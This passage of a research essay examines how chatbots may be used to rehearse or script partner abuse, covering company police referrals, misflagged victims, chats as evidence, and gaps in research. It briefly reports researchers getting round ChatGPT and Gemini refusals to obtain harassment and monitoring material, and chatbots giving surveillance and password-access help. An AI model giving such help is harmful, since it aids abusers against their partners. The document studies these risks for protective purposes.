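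The company cited two cases as proof that referrals help. One was a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida, which appears to be Zhou's. In the other, a Brazilian farmer was accused of spending two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers, which he denies. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian government. The police held him for 54 days, and he was released on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from the boy. He must therefore have been arrested in June, before the quarter that the figure covers.

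Less is known about other companies. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, the consultant Markus Brinsa (2026) writes that Anthropic reported two Claude conversations to the police within six weeks, one from a user who had allegedly threatened its chief executive. Brinsa adds that Anthropic has published no threshold for making such reports.

OpenAI's change should help with stalkers, who may describe their feelings about a woman at length without saying when they might act. But "imminent" harm is a poor description of coercive control, which may go on for years without reaching a crisis. If Colin rehearsed only a threat to stop paying for Ruth's car, he would probably fall below the threshold however often he practised it. That may be right for a rule about calling the police, but it leaves police referrals mostly for people who might kill or seriously injure someone,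 and companies need another response to the rest.

### Victims whom the system takes for abusers

A false positive is a harmless conversation flagged as preparation for abuse. It would annoy most people or invade their privacy, but it could put a victim of abuse in danger.

In the test by Chang and colleagues, a woman asks for a letter of apology and promises to keep her location on. Her conversation names a partner and involves tracking and a quarrel about control. A classifier might correctly flag it as abuse and still get wrong who was abusing whom. Ruth's chats could look worse, because she mentions Colin every night, refers to a court order, asks when he will be out, and in a bad moment might write that she wishes he were dead.

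If the company closed her account, she might lose her safety plan and her record of what he had done. OpenAI lets people appeal, but a frightened person would have to explain her private life to a stranger. A police visit could be worse if Colin opened the door. *Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection* describes a bias that might also make an abused man more likely to be mistaken for the abuser.

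Even a message meant to help can reach the wrong person. In April OpenAI said it would soon let adults choose a "trusted contact" to be notified when the user may need support. Many people would choose their partner. A controlling man could insist that his partner choose him, and he would then learn from a notification that she had been upset enough to confide in a chatbot.

### Whether to warn the target

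Ruth has the most to gain from knowing what Colin has typed, because she could then stay somewhere else, tell her employer or save his messages. OpenAI's published policy mentions the police, parents and trusted contacts, but not the person at risk. It is unsettled whether the law requires a warning.

A company has practical reasons to be cautious about warning the target. It may have only her first name, and could frighten the wrong woman. It might write to an address that Colin can read, since many of the abusers in the New York research controlled their partners' accounts. It would also have to reveal something he said in private, which might be a fantasy, a scene from a novel or one of the unwanted violent thoughts that trouble people with obsessive compulsive disorder. On the invented figures, most warnings sent after both stages would be wrong.

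A better rule might be to pass serious cases to someone who can check them and knows how to approach a victim safely. Police in England and Wales already have a scheme, called Clare's Law, for telling people about a partner's abusive past. But the police have often treated incidents of stalking in isolation, and a referral based on one conversation could lead to the same mistake. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet law clinic, describes reported talks between the Canadian government and OpenAI about having independent experts assess flagged conversations before anyone calls the police. The experts could include people from domestic abuse services, and could contact the target when that seemed safer than not telling her. They would still need a way to verify what the user had written, and strangers would read the chats of far more people than OpenAI now refers.

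Most of these objections do not apply when the target herself made the report. She already knows about the danger, has given an address she considers safe, and has a strong claim to be told whether the company has acted.

### Chats as evidence

Chatbot conversations can also serve as evidence after a crime. Aurora Tila was 13 when her former boyfriend killed her in Piacenza, Italy. She had asked ChatGPT what a toxic relationship was and how to tell one from true love. The OECD's *ChatGPT Conversations Used as Evidence in Aurora Tila Stalking and Murder Case* (2026) collects Italian newspaper headlines from March 2026 reporting that the judges who convicted him had treated her questions as proof that he had been stalking her.

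The victim's own chats provided evidence that stalking cases often lack, a dated record of what she was experiencing, written before anyone thought of a trial. One of the automatically generated summaries in the OECD entry wrongly attributes her questions to the accused, which shows how easily such a record can be misread.

An abuser's chats could be just as informative, but a court needs to see the chatbot's replies as well as his messages. The Brazilian farmer's lawyer complains that OpenAI gave investigators only what his client had typed. ChatGPT's replies matter to the defence because a man who was answering a chatbot's leading questions may look different from one who volunteered a plan. They matter to victims too, since they would show whether the chatbot encouraged the abuser.

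This use of chats conflicts with privacy. Keeping conversations longer preserves more evidence for future cases like Tila's, but it also leaves more for a controlling partner to find. An abuser who has his victim's password could read her questions about leaving him.

### Models that nobody monitors

All of these methods work only if a company can see the conversation. But anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose maker has released its trained parameters, and run it on their own computer. No company then receives the messages, so none can classify, review or report them. Police could still find the chats if they seized the computer.

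Stricter monitoring could push some abusers towards these models, particularly those who already know they are doing wrong, but most would probably not switch. A man who thinks of himself as the injured party has little reason to hide. The typical abuser in the New York research used whatever was already on the phone, and Zhou typed his plan into the most popular chatbot in the world.

For those who do move, the target's report is the only one of the five signals that remains. Ruth would have to take it to the police, because no company would have an account to close.

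## Why there is so little research

Few researchers have looked at how people use chatbots against a partner. The best evidence of this gap comes from McGlynn and colleagues, who searched for every study on chatbots and violence against women and girls. The reasons for the gap are less certain, because the evidence for them is mainly researchers' own remarks, one technology employee's account and the contents of a few safety tests.

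### What the review found

McGlynn and colleagues searched seven academic databases, Google, university libraries and academic networking sites until the end of January 2026. They combined 12 search terms for technology with 14 for harm. The technology terms included "chatbot", "virtual assistant", "conversational agent", "GenAI", "AI girlfriend", ChatGPT, Character.AI and Replika. The harm terms included "stalk", "coerc" and "harass", shortened to match any ending, and broader terms such as "stigma" and "sexual".

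| Result of the review | Number |
|---|---|
| Records found | 2,345 |
| Works kept | 16 |
| Academic studies | 12 |
| Reports by organisations such as UNESCO | 4 |
| Academic studies counted as peer-reviewed | 5 |
| Studies of Replika alone | 6 |
| Studies using data from 2023 or earlier | 9 |
| Academic studies that framed the harm as violence against women | 1 |

Even 16 overstates how much is known about people who use chatbots against a real target. McGlynn and colleagues describe eight of the academic studies individually, four of which are about chatbots harassing their own users. In one of the others, Matteo Collu and colleagues asked chatbots how to harass particular people and got advice that included surveillance techniques. Another compared chatbots' answers to questions about killing a woman with their answers to questions about killing a man. None of the eight appears to have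 studied people who had used a chatbot to abuse someone.

The review excluded research on chatbots that help victims, on bias in training data, and on men who verbally abuse chatbots. The last exclusion made sense for a project about harm to women, but it may have removed the research closest to rehearsal. If Colin shouted at a companion he had modelled on Ruth, researchers might record him only as a man abusing a chatbot.

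The count of five peer-reviewed studies is probably too low, because McGlynn and colleagues put conference papers in the same group as unreviewed preprints. The leading computer science conferences review full papers before accepting them, and researchers in the field publish much of their best work there. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) was presented at one of these conferences and seems to be among the 12.

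### What has appeared since

At least nine studies dated 2026 deal with language models and partner abuse. Four are about support for victims, including the studies by Chang and colleagues and Prakash and colleagues, and an audit of 36 chatbots built for domestic violence victims, which found that 16 had no privacy policy. Two are about recognising abuse in text. The other three test requests an abuser might make, including the study of excuses by Lyu and colleagues.

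Another is *AI-Facilitated Coercive Control* by Kim, Ristenpart and Dell, from April 2026. According to *AI Safety Interfaces for Domestic Violence Support*, an unsigned white paper, ChatGPT and Gemini refused the three researchers' straightforward requests for harmful material. When the researchers found ways round the refusals, the chatbots produced material that could help with harassment, intimidation and monitoring.

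The third paper, *Agentic Relationship Harm* (Tan, Igarashi and Echizen, 2026), tested 110 prompts on a small model running on a local computer. Half were written as if by people trying to manipulate someone, and half as if by possible victims. Adding a filter designed for harmful relationships raised the refusal rate for manipulative requests by 33.6 percentage points compared with a general safety instruction, and the rate of protective replies by 39.1 points. A second model judged the filtered replies and found no harmful help in them, but its scores also decided which replies to block, so that result was partly guaranteed by the design. Some of the prompts also concern romance fraud, which has little to do with controlling a partner.

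The review would have excluded most of the research on supporting victims, so the count of nine is not directly comparable with its 12. Even so, three studies of abusers' requests in one year is clear progress. All three tested chatbots rather than observing abusers.

### Whether researchers fail to recognise the harm

McGlynn and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to "epistemic invisibility", by which they mean that researchers do not see the harm because it does not count as harm under their usual concepts. Only one of the 12 academic studies called its subject violence against women; it found that ChatGPT repeated myths about rape. Five others touched on gender or abuse but analysed it little, and six described abusive conduct without identifying it as violence against women. One of these six compared chatbots' behaviour to "toxic human relationships" and wrote of "high attachment anxiety",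 where McGlynn and colleagues saw signs of domestic abuse.

Word choice affects which papers people find. Someone searching for research on coercive control is unlikely to find a paper about attachment anxiety, even though the researchers noticed that something was wrong. Collu and colleagues also showed that chatbots would help with harassment. They did not discuss gender, but their result is still useful to a woman being harassed.

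Researchers readily recognise partner violence when they study victims. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Prevention of Intimate Partner Violence* (2026), a literature review, links the emphasis of existing research to policies and services that prioritise crisis response over prevention. Lyu and colleagues likewise found that research on language models and partner violence concentrated on detecting toxic language, supporting victims and moderating content. The gap therefore seems narrower than "epistemic invisibility" suggests, because researchers have considered victims as chatbot users but have seldom considered abusers that way.

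Some of the gap may be due to delay. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and collecting data, analysing them and getting a paper through review takes time. Ristenpart and Dell worked on both the 2020 study of infidelity forums and *AI-Facilitated Coercive Control*, so at least some researchers who knew how abusers use technology went on to study chatbots.

### Whether catastrophic risks take the attention

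Another explanation is that AI safety work prioritises preventing catastrophes, such as those caused by biological weapons or systems that escape human control. McGlynn and colleagues note that the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025 and focused it on serious security risks. They want a separate institute to study AI's effects on women, girls and marginalised groups. The new name is good evidence of the government's priorities, but it does not show that the old institute would have studied stalking.

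The lists of harms that safety researchers use are another way to check the explanation. Llama Guard, Meta's program for screening messages to and from chatbots, has 14 hazard categories. Researchers also use these categories to build tests, as in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026). *HarmProfile* (2026) is a more recent study of harmful output from leading models.

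| List or test | Treatment of stalking, partner abuse or coercive control |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard categories, as listed in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* | None named; the closest is privacy, with "monitoring without consent" as an example |
| *HarmProfile* | "Surveillance & Stalking" is a named category, with an example about a partner |
| Tan and colleagues | Tests tactics of coercive control, such as isolation |
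| xAI's published evaluations, as of March 2026 | McGlynn and colleagues found no sign of a test for help with stalking |

Only one of the 14 categories in the Llama Guard list, indiscriminate weapons, is plainly about catastrophe. The others include fraud, defamation and intellectual property, so the list does not support the idea that catastrophes crowd out everything else. It covers breaches of licence agreements and could also have covered stalking.

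A better explanation for the omission may be that the categories sort harm by type of offence or content, and partner abuse involves several types. If Colin threatened to hurt Ruth, his request might count as violent crime. Tracking her would fall under privacy, and a false letter to her employer under defamation. A message meant to make her feel guilty about seeing her friends would probably not fit any category. Tan and colleagues similarly criticise general safety filters, which screen for violence, hate and open fraud and can miss manipulation that resembles ordinary relationship advice.

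*HarmProfile* shows that researchers can test for this abuse as a named category. In its example, a user asks for help getting a partner's passwords, and DeepSeek V4 Flash gives detailed instructions. One example does not show how many of the prompts in that category are about partners.

### Whether general harassment tests are enough

A company might reply that it already tests for harassment and does not need a separate test for partner abuse. *HelpBench* (2026), a study of how well models give safety advice, cites one such harassment test, a 2025 benchmark for harassment that unfolds over several messages. A benchmark is a standard set of tests that researchers use to compare models.

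Lyu and colleagues' results are a strong argument against relying on general tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote an excuse for digital abuse far more often when the target was a wife or live-in partner than when she was a stranger. A test that used only strangers would have given it a nearly perfect score. Even a test that included partners could hide the problem by averaging the results.

The same applies to system cards, the documents in which companies describe how they tested a new model. Readers could not tell from a single harassment score whether the model protects a stranger better than a wife. Lyu and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each kind of relationship.

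### Company teams and private chats

A technology employee told McGlynn and colleagues that an issue can be missed when it doesn't clearly belong to the team for harassment, adult content or child safety. That could explain why companies publish little about partner abuse. But it is one person's account, and it doesn't explain why university researchers, who can choose their own subjects, have also published so little.

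Privacy better explains some of the missing research. Zhang and colleagues say that the harms of companion chatbots remain underexplored partly because people's interactions with them are private. Without chat logs, researchers can't count how many people rehearse abuse or see how chatbots reply to them. But researchers can test what a chatbot will do when asked without anyone's logs. Lyu and colleagues needed only ordinary developer access to six chatbots.

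Researchers can also ask users for their chats, as Moore and colleagues did with people harmed by their chatbot use. In *Chat, Should I Leave Him?*, Tseng and Liang (2026) collected 90 prompts from 25 people who use AI for relationship advice, and interviewed 17 of those people. In *I'm Thinking of Ending Things*, Ungless and Sastry (2026) explored how people use language models during break-ups. Colin might turn to a chatbot in either situation. But a man who had practised threatening his former partner would be unlikely to volunteer, or might hand over only his more respectable prompts.

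### Why people are harder to study than chatbots

Studying abusers is difficult and can be dangerous, but Bellini has done it in perpetrator programmes. Such research needs the cooperation of a programme, trained staff, and a plan in case a man reveals that he is about to hurt someone.

Testing chatbots is much easier. Lyu and colleagues sent their main set of 9,600 requests on a single day in December 2025. Their university's ethics commission confirmed that they did not need a review, because no people were involved. A researcher with a small grant has good reason to prefer this kind of study, which may be why all three recent studies of abusers' requests tested chatbots.

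Research with victims also takes time. McGlynn and colleagues interviewed no victims because they could not arrange proper support, payment and the chance to withdraw within their five-month project. They relied instead on organisations that work with victims and on accounts that victims had already published. Prakash and colleagues also avoided recruiting victims, and based their questions on public posts and published research.

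Victims may not come forward because they do not know that the abuser used a chatbot, or do not regard what happened as abuse. This is a strong explanation for the lack of evidence on rehearsal, which the target may never see, but a weaker one for other uses. In *Chapter One*, a survivor writing as jessmaeve describes how a partner's use of AI, with transcripts and prompts, "hardened suspicion into a script of control". Hers is a single account from one side of a relationship, but she knew about the AI. McGlynn and colleagues cite a UN study in which 23.8% of women in public life said they had experienced online violence involving AI. The women could report only what they recognised, and the figure is not limited to chatbots or partners.

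### Whether the review missed a larger field

The gap might be smaller than it looks, because the review's search terms did not include "LLM" or "large language model", which computer security researchers often use where others write "chatbot". The abstract of the paper by Tan and colleagues contains none of the review's 12 technology terms, so the same search, if limited to titles and abstracts, would miss the paper.

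Wider search terms would probably have found more studies, but not a large body of research. Lyu and colleagues, who started from different literature, also call the research "sparse". In their survey of related work, Chang and colleagues cite only *AI-Facilitated Coercive Control* on how abusers can use these systems.

### Whether the harm is too rare to study

There may be little research because few people use chatbots this way. The small number of known cases is consistent with that, but also with most cases staying private. The shortage of evidence cannot show that the harm is rare until someone has looked for it properly.

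Even if chatbots play a part in only a small share of abuse, they could affect many people. The ONS counts 4.7 million people as victims in England and Wales in a year. If chatbots played a part in the abuse of 1% of them, a percentage invented for illustration, that would be 47,000 people. This would be enough to justify a few inexpensive studies, but not to show that the subject deserves more money than other causes of abuse.

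### Studies that could start now

Perpetrator programmes could add a few questions to the interviews they already hold. The questions should ask about particular acts rather than "abuse", such as using a chatbot to write to a partner, to practise a conversation with her, or to decide who was right in a quarrel. Staff should ask again in later sessions, when some men may admit more. The answers would give the first estimate of how common these uses are among men in such programmes, who may differ from abusers whom nobody has reported.

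Police files could provide evidence that does not depend on what a man admits. Researchers could take a random sample of closed stalking and coercive control cases in which officers had copied the suspect's phone, and look for chatbot conversations about the victim. Two people would separately classify each conversation as fantasy, rehearsal, scripting, planning or validation. They would also compare its date with the dates of the offences. Finding a rehearsal before an offence would show that the sequence happens, though not that the rehearsal caused the offence.

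Finding no such conversations would also be informative. If 300 randomly chosen files contained none, the true share among similar files would probably be below 1% (about 3 divided by 300), assuming the phone copies were complete. Many would be incomplete, since a man can delete his chats or use another device. Officials who review domestic killings could ask the same questions about chatbots, and would be less likely to miss something because they examine each case in more depth.

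Chatbot companies could most directly measure how common such rehearsal is, because they already have the conversations and have shown that they can classify them in bulk. Lyu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chatterji and others, which found that messages unrelated to work had grown from 53% to over 70% of consumer use of ChatGPT. Anthropic went further in its research on personal guidance by examining relationship advice separately. A company could extend this work to count requests for messages to a partner, practice conversations with a named person, and mentions of someone who has refused contact.

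Moore and colleagues found that software often mislabels messages of this kind, so domestic abuse specialists should check a sample of the results. The company could publish totals and error rates without releasing anyone's chats. OpenAI could also publish how many of its police referrals concerned a partner or former partner.

Support services could ask victims whether the abuser had shown or sent them anything written by a chatbot. Refuge (2025) reports that referrals to its technology safety and economic abuse team rose by 62% in the first nine months of 2025, compared with the same period in 2024. The charity attributes the rise partly to the team becoming better known, so the figure does not measure how much the abuse itself grew. But a team with so many referrals could learn a lot from asking this question, although the answers would reveal only some of the ways abusers use chatbots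 to script what they say to victims, and very little about how they use them to rehearse abuse.

Researchers who test chatbots could take an existing harassment benchmark, change the target from a stranger to a wife, a girlfriend and a former partner, and publish the results for each target separately. The test should also include victims' questions, so that a model could not score well by refusing everyone. Prakash and colleagues have already collected questions of both kinds, and flagged 54 of the 193 in their final set as "potentially adversarial".
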